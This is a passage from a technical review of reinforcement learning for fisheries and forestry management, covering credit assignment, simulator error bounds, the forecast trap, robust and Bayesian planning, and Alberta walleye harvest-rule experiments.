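*Eligibility traces* let a reward update many earlier decisions at once. The algorithm keeps a weight for each recent decision and multiplies it by γλ at every step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Without discounting (γ = 1) and with λ at 0.9, a common choice, a decision 60 steps back keeps 0.2 percent of its weight. With λ at 0.99 it keeps 55 percent, but the updates then behave much like Monte Carlo returns and have similarly high variance. Traces also treat recent actions as the most important,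 and Pignatelli and colleagues warn that this reinforces actions close to the outcome even when a much earlier one was responsible. In a forest, waiting one more year before felling would get far more credit than the thinning that made the trees valuable.

*Return redistribution* aims to identify the decisions that affected the outcome. In Arjona-Medina and colleagues' method, RUDDER, a neural network with a memory processes a run step by step and predicts the final total reward at each point. The algorithm gives each change in the prediction as an immediate reward. If the predicted total rises from 100 to 105 when the stand is thinned, the thinning receives a reward of 5 that year. A correction at the end makes the rewards add up to the true total, so the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor.

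RUDDER learned far faster than TD and Monte Carlo methods on small tasks built around delayed rewards. Its results were more mixed on 52 Atari games, where adding it to PPO sped up learning on 32 and slowed it on 20. The final score was higher on 29 games and lower on 23. The gains were clearest on games with long delays.

The method still needs enough runs to train its predictor, which has to find the same 5 units in the same noisy totals. It can do better than a simple average if the record of a run explains some of the noise, such as a storm that lowered the payoff. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their network struggles with very long sequences and can create spurious rewards.

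One of the simpler later methods, described in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), divides the total reward equally among all steps. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that giving every step the final reward credits useless actions in successful runs and penalizes useful ones in failed runs. For example, a good thinning would look bad if a storm later flattened the stand.

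The choice of method seems to matter more as delays grow. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moved a set of rewards in the video game Crafter to the end of each episode. PPO alone could not learn the task. Two reward redistribution methods performed similarly in episodes of length 150, but at 1,000 one scored about twice as much as the other.

*Potential-based reward shaping* uses the analyst's knowledge instead of a learned predictor. The analyst chooses a function Φ that scores how promising each state is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step. For a forest, Φ might be the market value of the standing timber. Over T steps these additions sum to

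γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in between cancels out. The starting state is the same for every policy, so shaping leaves the best policy unchanged as long as Φ is zero at the end. If training stops at year 60 with trees still standing and Φ counts their value, the analyst has changed the objective.

A poor choice of Φ can slow learning down. Using market value as Φ would penalise the thinning at first, because it removes timber, and the algorithm would still have to learn about the later gain. In one test by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the first two moves on a grid lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 points 18 steps later, while any other opening gained 50 points immediately. They tried several kinds of shaping with three versions of Φ, all based on their redistributed rewards. Shaping was still much slower than RUDDER because the original reward still arrived at the end.

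A *proxy reward* replaces the final payoff with something measurable earlier, such as tree diameter ten years after thinning. If diameter captured the full 5 units and only ten years of noise, the example would need 13 rotations per action instead of 77. Proxies are even more tempting for outcomes that respond slowly, such as permafrost in BoreaRL. Unlike shaping, a proxy changes the objective. Trees grow thickest when they have few neighbours, so a policy that maximises diameter would thin far too heavily. An analyst can check for this by simulating the finished policy to the end of the rotation and scoring it on the real objective.

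### Making fewer decisions

Another approach is to make decisions less often. With one decision every ten years, a 60-year rotation has six steps, and one-step errors of 1 unit add up to about 2.4, compared with 7.7 with yearly decisions. In Park and colleagues' robot experiments, methods that shortened the horizon made much better use of large datasets, although none fully solved all four tasks.

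Xu and colleagues point out that a policy that commits to a sequence of actions cannot respond to anything that happens before the sequence ends. A fishery that fixed its catches for five years would keep fishing through a collapse in the second year. There are also more options to search, since ten possible catch limits a year give 100,000 possible five-year plans. Holding one limit for all five years leaves only ten options, but rules out a gradual reduction.

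Training can also begin with short problems and lengthen them gradually. *h1* (2025) proves that this reduces the data needed by an amount that grows exponentially with the horizon, in a model where a run earns a reward only if every step is correct. If each of 60 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, only about one run in 550 earns a reward, so an algorithm that starts with the full problem rarely sees one to learn from. The result applies better to goals such as never letting a fish stock fall below a limit than to timber income, which is rarely all or nothing.

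Direct policy search, which water researchers have used on the Nile, scores whole trajectories, so it doesn't have to work out which step deserves the credit. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) combine this with common random numbers. They draw a fixed set of scenarios in advance, each a list of random numbers, and run every candidate policy on all of them. The average score is then a deterministic function of the policy's parameters.

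Ng and Jordan prove that the number of scenarios needed to score policies reliably grows only polynomially with the effective horizon. This number also depends on how complex the policies are, but for problems with finitely many actions it does not depend on the number of states. Each run can also stop early, because with a yearly discount factor of 0.97, rewards after year 174 contribute at most 0.5 percent of the largest possible total.

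This works well for a harvest control rule with three parameters. A neural network may have thousands, and a total score does not show which of them to change. The search can also fit the scenarios too closely. If none of them contains a ten-year drought, a rule that would survive one gets no higher score for it.

### Following gradients through the simulator

If the simulator consists of smooth equations, a computer can directly calculate how a slight change in an early action would affect the final payoff. It applies the chain rule, multiplying the effect of the action on the next state by the effect of that state on the one after, and so on to the end. The analyst fixes the random numbers for each run, as in Ng and Jordan's method, so the calculation assigns credit exactly for that run without comparing thousands of noisy totals.

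A product of many factors can become extremely small or large. If each extra tonne of fish leaves 0.9 extra tonnes a year later, then after 60 years only 0.002 tonnes remain. The gradient is small because the effect itself is small. If each extra tonne leaves 1.1, the effect grows to about 300 tonnes, and a tiny change in the first year can greatly change the final result.

Thresholds are a further difficulty. Suppose a rule closes a fishery when the stock falls below a limit. Raising the limit slightly usually changes nothing in a given run, so the gradient is zero. The result jumps when the limit passes one of the simulated stock sizes. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (Aroosh and Taitler, 2026) plots the same pattern for power stations that switch on above a minimum output, with flat areas in the score separated by cliffs. Programmers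 can replace each on/off switch with a gradual transition, but light smoothing leaves the areas nearly flat, and heavy smoothing moves the best solution away from that of the original problem.

Aroosh and Taitler's remedy is to add random noise to the actions during training, so that the search also samples nearby decisions. Their adaptive version adds more noise at the time steps where the total reward is most sensitive to the action. They tested it on simulated networks of 15 and 30 reservoirs with random rainfall, over 120 steps. The policy set water releases and was penalized whenever a reservoir's level left its target range. The comparison methods included JaxPlan, an existing program that also uses gradients through a smoothed simulator.

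| Method | Average penalty, 15 reservoirs (thousands) | Average penalty, 30 reservoirs (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,567 | 3,821 |
| Gradients without noise | 684 | 2,220 |
| JaxPlan | 689 | 2,364 |
| Gradients with fixed noise, standard deviation 1 | 250 | 1,218 |
| Gradients with fixed noise, standard deviation 3 | 248 | 1,116 |
| Gradients with adaptive noise | 247 | 816 |

With 15 reservoirs, noise reduced the penalty by almost two-thirds, and fixed and adaptive noise performed about equally well. With 30 reservoirs, adaptive noise did about 27 percent better than the best fixed level. The adaptive noise was concentrated in the early steps, where decisions most affected the rest of the run.

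PPO did poorly partly because its training run was short. Each method had 3,000 training iterations, which gave PPO about 360,000 simulated steps, and deep RL often needs millions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that gradients make better use of a short training run, but weak evidence about what PPO could achieve with a long one. The task also applied penalties at every step, so it did not test the hardest case for credit assignment, where the only reward comes at the end of a rotation.

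## Theory of wrong simulators and slow evidence

Good credit assignment helps an algorithm find the policy that works best in its simulator. That policy may work less well in a real lake or forest if the simulator models it inaccurately. Theory can show how much damage a given simulator error could do and how many years of data a manager would need to detect the error.

### How much a small error can matter

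The standard result is the *simulation lemma*, which the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the value of the same policy in two MDPs that have the same rewards but different transition probabilities, here the simulator and the real system. The *L1 distance* measures how much the transition probabilities differ for a given state and action. It is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. If the simulator gives a healthy stock no chance of collapsing next year and the true chance is 0.5 percent, the probabilities of collapse and of no collapse are each off by 0.005, so the distance is 0.01.

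Suppose the distance is never more than e and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The real value V and the simulated value V̂ then satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ γe / (2(1 − γ)²)

The denominator contains a square because an error can occur in each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) years, and each error can affect all later rewards, which are worth up to 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.97, the largest possible value is 33.3. An e of 0.01 allows a misjudgement of up to 5.4, or about 16 percent of that maximum. When e reaches about 0.06, the bound equals the maximum and is no longer informative.

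Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this formula is too pessimistic for larger errors, because it lets the same probability go wrong again every year. They prove that the exact limit is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2))

They also construct a case that reaches it. In fishery terms, the simulated stock pays 1 every year for ever, while the real stock pays the same but has a yearly chance e/2 of collapsing permanently. With a discount factor of 0.97, the simulator's error is as follows:

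| Yearly chance of collapse that the simulator omits | e | Original bound (% of maximum value) | Actual overestimate (% of maximum value) | Chance that a 30-year record contains no collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 16% | 14% | 86% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 32% | 24% | 74% |
| 3% | 0.06 | 97% | 49% | 40% |

The limit on e applies to each step, so shorter steps need a more accurate simulator. With monthly steps and the equivalent discount factor of 0.9975, an e of 0.01 allows a misjudgement of 67 percent.

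A manager who adopts the policy that scores best in the simulator can lose up to twice the simulator's error in valuing a policy, because the simulator may overestimate the value of that policy and underestimate the value of the truly best one. With an e of 0.01 and yearly steps, the loss can reach 28 percent of the maximum value.

All of these figures are worst cases, because the lemma assumes that the largest error occurs in every state and that all the errors push the value in the same direction. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version for simulators fitted to data, which adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. This term is hard to keep small in a fishery, where managers usually train a new policy in order to do something different.

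### When feedback corrects the error

Managers usually do better than the worst case if they measure the stock every year and respond. In the earlier example, with r = 0.5 and K = 1,000 tonnes, the best escapement was 469 tonnes and the expected catch was 124.5 tonnes a year. If r is really 0.45, a manager who keeps leaving 469 tonnes will catch about 112 tonnes a year, nearly the most the stock can supply. But a manager who uses the same model to fix the catch at 124.5 tonnes will fish the stock out in about 16 years.

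Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They proved that if the controller treats a slightly wrong model as exact, the loss grows at most with the square of the parameter error, so halving the error cuts the upper bound on the loss to a quarter. The guarantee requires errors small enough for the controller to keep the real system stable.

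Feedback is less reliable near a threshold. Fan and Ramadge (2020) point out in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a small change in state can cause a large change in value at the boundary between stability and instability, as when a push to a robot's leg makes it fall. Fish stocks may have such boundaries too. In the one-species model in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, by Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, the stock can settle at a high or a low level under the same number of predators, and a run of bad luck can tip it from one to the other. If a rise in predator numbers causes the drop, returning them to their old level may not bring the stock back. By the time a survey shows the drop, it may be too late for a smaller catch to help.

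### Why optimising makes matters worse

The simulation lemma applies to any policy, including one that nobody has optimised. Searching for the policy with the highest simulated value adds a problem, because the search favours policies whose value the simulator overestimates.

Suppose 100 harvest rules would each earn 100 in the real fishery, and the simulator's estimate for each rule has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the rule that looks best will score about 125. With a million rules, it will score about 149. The effect is smaller in practice because similar rules tend to have similar errors. When the rules differ in real quality, the search can also choose a worse rule because its error is more favorable.

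Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) show in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that optimising a policy over a sample of simulators overestimates its performance, even if the errors in the simulators' parameters average to zero. They call this *simulation optimization bias*.

High average accuracy does little to stop a policy from exploiting a simulator's errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator may be 99 percent accurate and still get one crucial transition wrong, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. For example, a fishery simulator might fit every year on record but make depleted stocks recover too quickly, because the record contains few depleted stocks. Heavy fishing followed by a short closure would then earn a very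 high reward in the simulator, so a policy search would favor it.

Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most. On simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered. But the method needs real data from those regions, which in a fishery could mean depleting the stock to see how fast it recovers.

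*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some disagreement between transition models is almost unavoidable. Two different models with finitely many states and actions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

The disagreement may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates a safe horizon, within which the two models never prefer opposite policies from a pair, each by more than a chosen margin. If e is 0.01 and the margin is one year's maximum reward, the safe horizon is about 15 years. Extending it to the 33 years implied by a discount factor of 0.97 would require e to be below about 0.002.

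### Wrong numbers, wrong equations and a changing climate

A simulator with *parameter error* has the right equations but the wrong numbers, such as an r of 0.5 when the true value is 0.45. More data usually reduce this error if they cover the right conditions.

*Structural error* means that no choice of parameter values would make the simulator right. The logistic growth curve, for example, has no tipping point, whatever the values of r and K. If an analyst fits this curve to a stock that has a tipping point, more data will only make the analyst more certain of the best-fitting wrong curve.

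The dynamics can also change after the analyst has built the simulator. In one of their model fisheries, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues represent climate change with a growth rate that drifts steadily. A simulator with a fixed growth rate can match such a fishery at one moment, but it will become less accurate as the real rate drifts away from the fixed one.

Drift also makes old data misleading. Suppose the logarithm of recruitment, the number of young fish joining the stock each year, varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4, the value in the Alberta walleye model, and its mean falls by 0.01 a year. Averaging over more years reduces the noise but makes the estimate more out of date. Averaging about the last 15 years gives the smallest typical error, about 12 percent. A 60-year average would typically be off by about 0.30 on the log scale, or some 35 percent.

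### How long the evidence takes

How long would it take to notice a single lasting shift in recruitment? If the yearly values are independent, the number of years needed is

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × σ/d]²

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly noise and d is the size of the shift. The first number limits false alarms to 5 percent in a one-sided test, and the second gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift. With σ = 0.4, a shift of 0.1 takes about 99 years to detect and a shift of 0.2 about 25 years.

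These figures assume that the manager knows the old average exactly. If the old average comes from 30 years of surveys, its own error makes the test much slower:

| Fall in average log recruitment | Fall in typical recruitment | Years to detect if the old average is known | Years to detect if it comes from 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 99 | Never |
| 0.2 | 18% | 25 | 141 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 11 | 18 |
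| 0.4 | 33% | 7 | 8 |

"Never" means that the test cannot reach an 80 percent chance of detection. Even with unlimited new data, it would detect a shift of 0.1 only about 39 percent of the time.

Good years may also tend to follow good years. With a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next, the test would take about 184 years instead of 99. Alberta's 30 or so walleye lakes could shorten it if they all had the same shift. With independent noise, they would supply 99 observations in just over three years. If the correlation between lakes were 0.3, because they share much of their weather, they would provide only as much information as about three independent lakes, and the test would take 32 years.

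Rare events, such as the bumper walleye generations, are harder still. With a yearly probability of 0.025, they are missing from about 47 percent of 30-year records, and a manager would have to wait about 118 years for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Detecting that they had become half as frequent, with the same error rates as before, would take roughly 800 years.

A 10 percent fall in recruitment may do little harm if the manager keeps responding to surveys. An unexpected chance of permanent collapse can do far more harm, and decades of records may contain no sign of it.

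### What a steady policy hides

Even a very long record may not help if the manager always does the same thing. Suppose a manager leaves 469 tonnes every year and catches 124.5 tonnes on average. Many combinations of r and K predict exactly that catch but recommend different policies:

| r | K (tonnes) | Predicted catch when leaving 469 tonnes | Best escapement (tonnes) | Predicted catch at the best escapement |
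|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 639 | 124.5 | 309 | 159.5 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 124.5 | 469 | 124.5 |
| 0.4 | 1,395 | 124.5 | 643 | 138.6 |

As long as the stock stays above the target, the fish left to breed always weigh 469 tonnes, so random good and bad years do not separate these models. All three would fit a century of perfect surveys equally well. The policy's feedback removes the variation that would distinguish the models, which control engineers call a problem of *closed-loop identifiability*. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) warns of the same problem in robotics, where a policy that disturbs the system too little leads to bad updates of the simulator's parameters.

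*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells out. The retailer doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more. If demand changes only for larger orders, refitting the simulator to ordinary sales will not reveal the change.

When an untried policy gradually becomes better than the current one without the manager knowing, the loss from staying with the current policy provably grows with the square of time. Suppose an untried harvest rule improves by one tonne a year relative to the current one. The manager loses 1 tonne in the first year, 2 in the second and so on, for a total of 55 tonnes after 10 years and 820 after 40. The manager can discover the change only by departing from the current rule, and if nothing has changed and the alternative is worse, every departure reduces the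 harvest.

### The forecast trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) argues that choosing the model that forecasts best can lead to worse decisions, and the logistic stock shows how. If we ignore discounting to keep the numbers simple, the best escapement is K/2.

The true stock has r = 0.5 and K = 1,000, so the manager should leave 500 tonnes and catch 125 a year. Suppose there are only two candidate models. Model P has the right K but an r of 0.3. It recommends leaving 500 tonnes and predicts a catch of 75, so its policy is optimal but its forecast is 50 tonnes too low every year. Model Q has r = 0.7 and K = 600. It recommends leaving 300 tonnes and predicts a catch of 105, which is exactly what the manager would catch. Anyone comparing forecasts with results would choose Q and lose 20 tonnes a year without seeing any sign of a mistake.

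Boettiger's first example is a simulated ecosystem of striped bass, cormorants and three species of herring. The manager used one of two simplified models to choose fixed levels of fishing. With the model that made better forecasts, the manager achieved only 38 percent of the attainable value, but came close to the maximum with the other.

In the second example, a manager of a single stock updated the weights on the candidate models each year. The manager began with 99 percent confidence in a model that forecast poorly but recommended almost the ideal policy. The data quickly shifted that confidence to a model that forecast better but led the manager to overfish. Compared with not learning, updating lowered the value by 58 percent with two candidate models and by 32 percent with 42 models.

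The example shows that learning can spoil a good policy, but the starting point favours the manager who doesn't learn. Real managers don't know in advance which model gives the right policy, so they can't choose to start with 99 percent confidence in it. Someone who started with the overfishing model would have had little to lose by learning. Boettiger also acknowledges that the simulations cannot show how common the trap is.

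An earlier version of the paper, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), states that the trap is possible only if models other than the true one lead to the best policy and the true model is missing from the candidates. Adding the true model to P and Q helps, but slowly. At an escapement of 300 tonnes, it makes the same forecast as Q, so the data cannot separate them. A manager who gave the true model and Q equal weight would leave 360 tonnes, where their forecasts differ by 14 tonnes, or about 3 percent of the stock before fishing. With 10 percent noise in yearly growth, it could take decades to tell them apart.

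Which model forecasts better also depends on the escapement at which the analyst scores them. At an escapement of 500 tonnes, Q would be wrong by 67 tonnes and P by 50. Testing models under the conditions that a better policy would create can therefore expose a misleading model, but it won't always. In Boettiger's second example, the misleading model also made better forecasts for an unfished stock.

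Managers can create those conditions by temporarily fishing less than any of their models recommends. In the logistic example with 10 percent noise, leaving 400 tonnes instead of 300 would reduce the initial catch by 100 tonnes and expose Q's error in about 24 years. Leaving 500 would reduce the initial catch by 200 tonnes and expose the error in about six years. In this case the fish left behind are also a good investment, but the manager doesn't know that in advance.

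### Remedies and their costs

A *robust MDP* replaces the single simulator with a set of possible ones and looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

maximise over π the minimum over P in U of J(π, P)

Here U is the set of transition models that the analyst considers possible. Dann and colleagues point out that such methods often need this set in advance, which is a problem when nobody knows how wrong the simulator is.

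Planning for the worst case can greatly reduce the catch, and it does not always protect the stock. Suppose r may lie between 0.05 and 0.5, with a K of 1,000 tonnes and a discount factor of 0.97. Slow growth gives the lowest income, so the robust policy is the one that is optimal for r = 0.05, which leaves only 191 tonnes. If r is really 0.5, the manager will catch 77 tonnes a year instead of 124.5. Minimising the largest possible *regret*, the shortfall from what the manager could have earned with the correct r, would instead leave about 402 tonnes. A manager who wants to protect the stock should include that goal in the reward or set a minimum stock size.

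Robustness also has a drawback when the model is nearly right. Mania and colleagues compare their controller with an earlier robust design that tolerates larger errors. As the error shrinks, the guaranteed limit on the robust design's loss falls only in proportion to the error, while the limit for their controller falls with the square of the error.

*Domain randomization* draws new simulator parameters for each training episode. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the goal as a high average return over the whole family of simulators. The method is easy to add to most RL algorithms, and Muratore and colleagues prove that the optimization bias shrinks as the number of sampled simulators grows. In the example with 100 rules, averaging 25 simulators with independent errors would cut the expected overestimate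 from 25 to 5, but it would not reduce an error that all 25 share.

Averaging across simulators can also favor a policy that fails completely in one of them. A policy that scores 120 in nine simulators and 0 in the tenth averages 108, so it ranks above a policy that scores 100 in all ten.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that the loss from domain randomization can grow more slowly than the horizon, so the average loss per step eventually becomes small. The result assumes that the real system belongs to the family of simulators, and that the family is finite or varies smoothly. The policy also needs memory to infer from its observations which simulator the real system resembles. A robot that takes many actions a second may reach a small average loss quickly, but a fishery manager may have only 30 or 40 decisions.

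An *ensemble* is a group of models that the analyst fits separately, often to the same data. Where their predictions differ, the analyst can subtract a penalty from the reward so that the policy avoids poorly understood conditions. This counters the tendency of optimization to select policies whose value is overestimated, but it requires fitting and running several models. The penalty also keeps the policy close to past practice. If nobody has ever closed the fishery, the penalty may rule out a closure even when the stock needs one. The models may also agree and all be wrong, particularly if they share the same equations.

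*Bayesian planning* gives each candidate model a probability, updates the probabilities as data arrive, and treats them as part of the state. This allows active adaptive management, which none of the other methods does deliberately. If two models differ by 0.1 in average log recruitment and the noise is 0.4, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one takes about 96 years of typical data. If they differ by 0.2, it takes about 24 years. Bayesian updating is therefore no faster than the ordinary statistical test, but it lets the manager act sensibly before it is clear which model is right.

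Computation limits how many models such a planner can consider. Chapman and colleagues describe a proposal for managing Delaware Bay's horseshoe crabs, whose eggs feed migrating shorebirds. The proposal included several species but only two competing models. Parikh and colleagues note that Bayesian planning also assumes that one of the models is true. If that assumption holds, free information can never be expected to make decisions worse, but if it fails, more data can do harm, as in the forecast trap.

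Parikh and colleagues propose a more limited form of exploration for managers with many similar units, such as lakes. The manager tries other actions at random on a sample of units for a fixed period, with a cap on the expected loss. In simulations of vending machines, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive, refitting the simulator to ordinary sales data worked best if demand had changed at only a few machines, and experiments usually worked best if it had changed at many. The cap applies only to the loss that the current simulator predicts, so if the simulator underestimates the risk of collapse, it will also underestimate the loss from the experiment.

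## Simulation experiments in fisheries

Analysts usually test a learned harvest rule by training it in a simulated fishery and comparing it with simpler rules in the same simulator. If they also tune the simpler rules there, every rule has had the same chance to fit the simulated fish. The comparison can then show whether a neural network finds a better rule than a formula with one, two or three adjustable numbers.

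### Early experiments

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues started with a single-species fishery for which, by Reed's theorem, constant escapement is the best policy. They used an algorithm called TD3 to learn a harvest rule, which earned about as much reward as the best policy over 100 simulated runs. The learned rule set slightly smaller catches, mainly when the stock was large, and so left more fish in the water than the best policy would. Large stocks were rare in the simulations, so these mistakes reduced the reward only slightly.

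In the one-species fishery in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, the learned rule had a flaw at the other end of the range, where it called for heavy fishing of very small stocks. It correctly stopped fishing when the stock was just below the right escapement. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think the flaw is left over from early in training, when the policy often drove the stock close to extinction and catching the last fish earned the most reward. Later episodes almost never reached such small stocks, so training didn't correct the error. Neither flaw has much effect on a simulated score, but the second could do serious damage in a real fishery that adopted the rule when its stock was already depleted.

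Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also tested a longer delay between cost and benefit. In their second model, an ecosystem's environment slowly deteriorates towards a tipping point, and the manager can pay to slow or reverse the decline. The comparison policy spent exactly enough to cancel each step's deterioration. This held the ecosystem close to the tipping point, and random variation eventually pushed most runs over it. The learned policy spent far more at the start and earned less at first, but overtook the comparison policy by about the 200th step. In 3 of 100 runs, the ecosystem degraded so far that the learned policy stopped spending on restoration.

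This is good evidence that deep RL can learn to accept an early loss for a much later gain. It is weaker evidence that deep RL is necessary, because nobody tuned the comparison policy. A somewhat higher fixed level of spending might also have kept most runs away from the tipping point.

### Two harvested species and a predator

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues then moved to a model with three species. Species X and Y compete with each other, a predator Z eats both, and fishers catch either X alone or both X and Y. A run lasts 200 years unless one of the populations falls to 0.05, on a scale where unfished populations range from about 0.5 to 1. If that happens, the run ends with a penalty of 100 divided by the year. The penalty is therefore 10 in year 10 but only 0.5 in year 200, though ending the run also forfeits any later catches. The manager knows all three populations exactly.

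The experiments compared PPO with constant escapement and with *constant mortality*, which takes the same share of the stock every year. For the versions with two harvested species, each simple rule was tested with 2,601 pairs of settings and 100 simulated runs per pair. PPO trained for an hour or less with its default settings.

When fishers took only X, all the rules did about equally well. When they took both X and Y, PPO earned the most and constant escapement the least, even though constant escapement is the best kind of rule for a single species. PPO also did best in the climate-change version, where the growth rate of X fell by half over the first century.

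Most runs that ended early did so because the predator, Z, nearly died out. Heavy fishing of its prey, X and Y, leaves Z with too little food, but the simple rules set the catch of each species based only on that species' population. The learned rule looked like constant escapement with thresholds that depended on the other species, so it reduced fishing when Z became scarce. A manager using constant mortality could also protect Z by fishing at 80 percent of the most profitable rate, but this noticeably reduced average earnings.

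The learned rule had more information as well as more flexibility. A simple rule could also use the number of predators (Z), for example by taking a constant share of X and Y and closing the fishery whenever Z fell below a limit. That would add only one number to tune. The comparison didn't include such a rule, so we can't tell how much of the gain required a neural network.

To check that the result did not depend on a lucky choice of parameters, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues changed all of them at random, 100 times at each of five levels of variation, with typical changes of 4 to 20 percent. PPO still outperformed constant escapement. But they retrained PPO and retuned constant escapement for every altered fishery, so the check shows that RL has an advantage in many similar fisheries, not that a rule trained for one of them would work in another.

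### The Alberta walleye experiment

In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) compared stronger simple rules with one another and gave the manager poorer information. They used the walleye model with 20 age classes and a survey error of about 10 percent. In its rare bumper years, the number of young fish is 10 to 30 times what the spawning stock would normally produce. Each year the manager chooses an exploitation rate, which is the share of the catchable fish to take.

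The simplest rule uses the same exploitation rate every year. The default precautionary rule, which Canada recommends, uses the best constant rate as its maximum and sets its two stock sizes at 40 and 80 percent of a reference weight. The tuned precautionary rule has the same shape, but the analysts chose its maximum rate and both stock sizes by simulation.

The rule's three numbers were chosen by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to select the next settings to try. The search tried 70 combinations and ran each for 250 episodes of 1,000 years, or 17.5 million simulated years in total. PPO trained each neural network for 6 million yearly steps, which took just under two hours on one graphics processor. Tuning the rule used almost three times as many simulated years as training a network.

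One network saw only the total weight of fish in the survey, and the other also saw their mean weight. Each finished rule then managed 500 new episodes. The table gives average totals over 1,000 years for the three rewards that the study used:

| Rule | Total catch (kg per hectare) | Score that favours steady catches | Catch of fish older than ten (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237.3 | 400.6 | 96.4 |
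| Default precautionary rule | 228.6 | 364.6 | 91.3 |
| Tuned precautionary rule | 252.8 | 401.7 | 88.5 |
| RL with total weight | 250.3 | 402.4 | 92.7 |
| RL with total and mean weight | 249.5 | 391.3 | 126.9 |

A rule with three tuned numbers produced at least as large a total catch as a neural network with thousands of parameters. The study reports the rule's result as 252.8 ± 25.3, where 25.3 is the standard deviation between episodes, some of which happen to contain more bumper generations than others. The standard error of the average is much smaller, at 25.3/√500, or about 1.1.

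The tuned rule's lead of 15.5 over the constant rate is about ten standard errors of the difference, so it is real within this simulator. Its lead of 2.6 over RL with total weight is only 1.7 standard errors and could be chance. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues describe nearly all the rules as essentially equal on total catch, because they fall within one standard deviation of the best. That reasonably describes what a manager would notice, but the tuned rule still catches 6.5 percent more than the constant rate and 10.6 percent more than the default rule.

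The tuned rule closes the fishery when the survey shows less than 0.42 kilograms of fish per hectare. It raises the exploitation rate to 63 percent when the survey shows 2.13 kilograms or more, whereas the best constant rate is 13 percent. This lets the stock build up and then lets the fishery catch much of a bumper generation quickly. The default rule can't do this, because it never sets a rate above the constant one and lowers the rate when the stock is small. The two rules have exactly the same shape, so the default rule's problem on this measure comes from its parameter values.

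When the reward favoured steady catches, RL using total weight, the tuned rule and the constant rate performed too similarly to tell apart. The optimized rules all kept the exploitation rate fairly flat, near 12 or 13 percent. The Quantitative Fisheries Center, one of the groups behind the study, concludes in its briefing *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings* that RL "was unable to outperform classic solutions" for these simpler objectives.

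RL with mean weight did worse on steady catches than RL without it, by about eight standard errors. More information can't make the best possible rule worse, because the network could ignore the mean weight. The training must therefore have stopped short of a good rule. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think the network reacted too strongly to errors in the survey. They suggest averaging mean weight over several years, using a larger network and training for longer. Their networks received only the current year's survey, so the experiment did not test the use of past measurements recommended in the theory of partially observed fisheries.

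### Waiting for trophy fish

RL had a large advantage only when the reward was limited to fish older than ten. Given mean weight as well as total weight, it scored 126.9, 32 percent more than the constant rate.

Under this reward, walleye become catchable long before they become valuable. Nearly all of them are vulnerable to harvest by age seven. Even at 8.4 percent a year, the best constant harvest rate for trophy fishing, fishers would remove about 38 percent of the fish that would otherwise have lived to age 11, and would earn no reward for them.

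The learned rule avoids most of this waste by *pulse fishing*, which alternates short bursts of heavy fishing with closures. After a bumper year, the lake fills with small fish and the mean weight in the survey drops. The rule keeps the fishery closed while these fish grow. In one run plotted in the study, it then set an exploitation rate of about 75 percent when the large generation was 10 to 15 years old. Averaged over 500 simulations, the burst came roughly 8 to 15 years after the bumper year.

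Total weight alone isn't enough to time the burst of fishing, because it doesn't show how old the fish are. Under this reward, the other rules hardly responded to bumper generations and fished at a fairly stable rate.

Carl Walters, who co-wrote the study, had already shown in 1969 that pulse fishing can be the best policy when fishers can't avoid killing fish of all ages. RL arrived at the same strategy without a formula linking the exploitation rate to mean weight. According to the study, no standard formula of this kind exists.

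The extra measurement seems to have mattered more than the neural network. With total weight alone, RL scored 92.7, less than a constant fishing rate. Adding mean weight raised its score to 126.9. An obvious next test would be a rule that closes the fishery below a certain mean weight and allows fishing at a high fixed rate above it. This rule would have only two numbers to tune, and if it scored close to 126.9, managers could get most of the benefit without a neural network.

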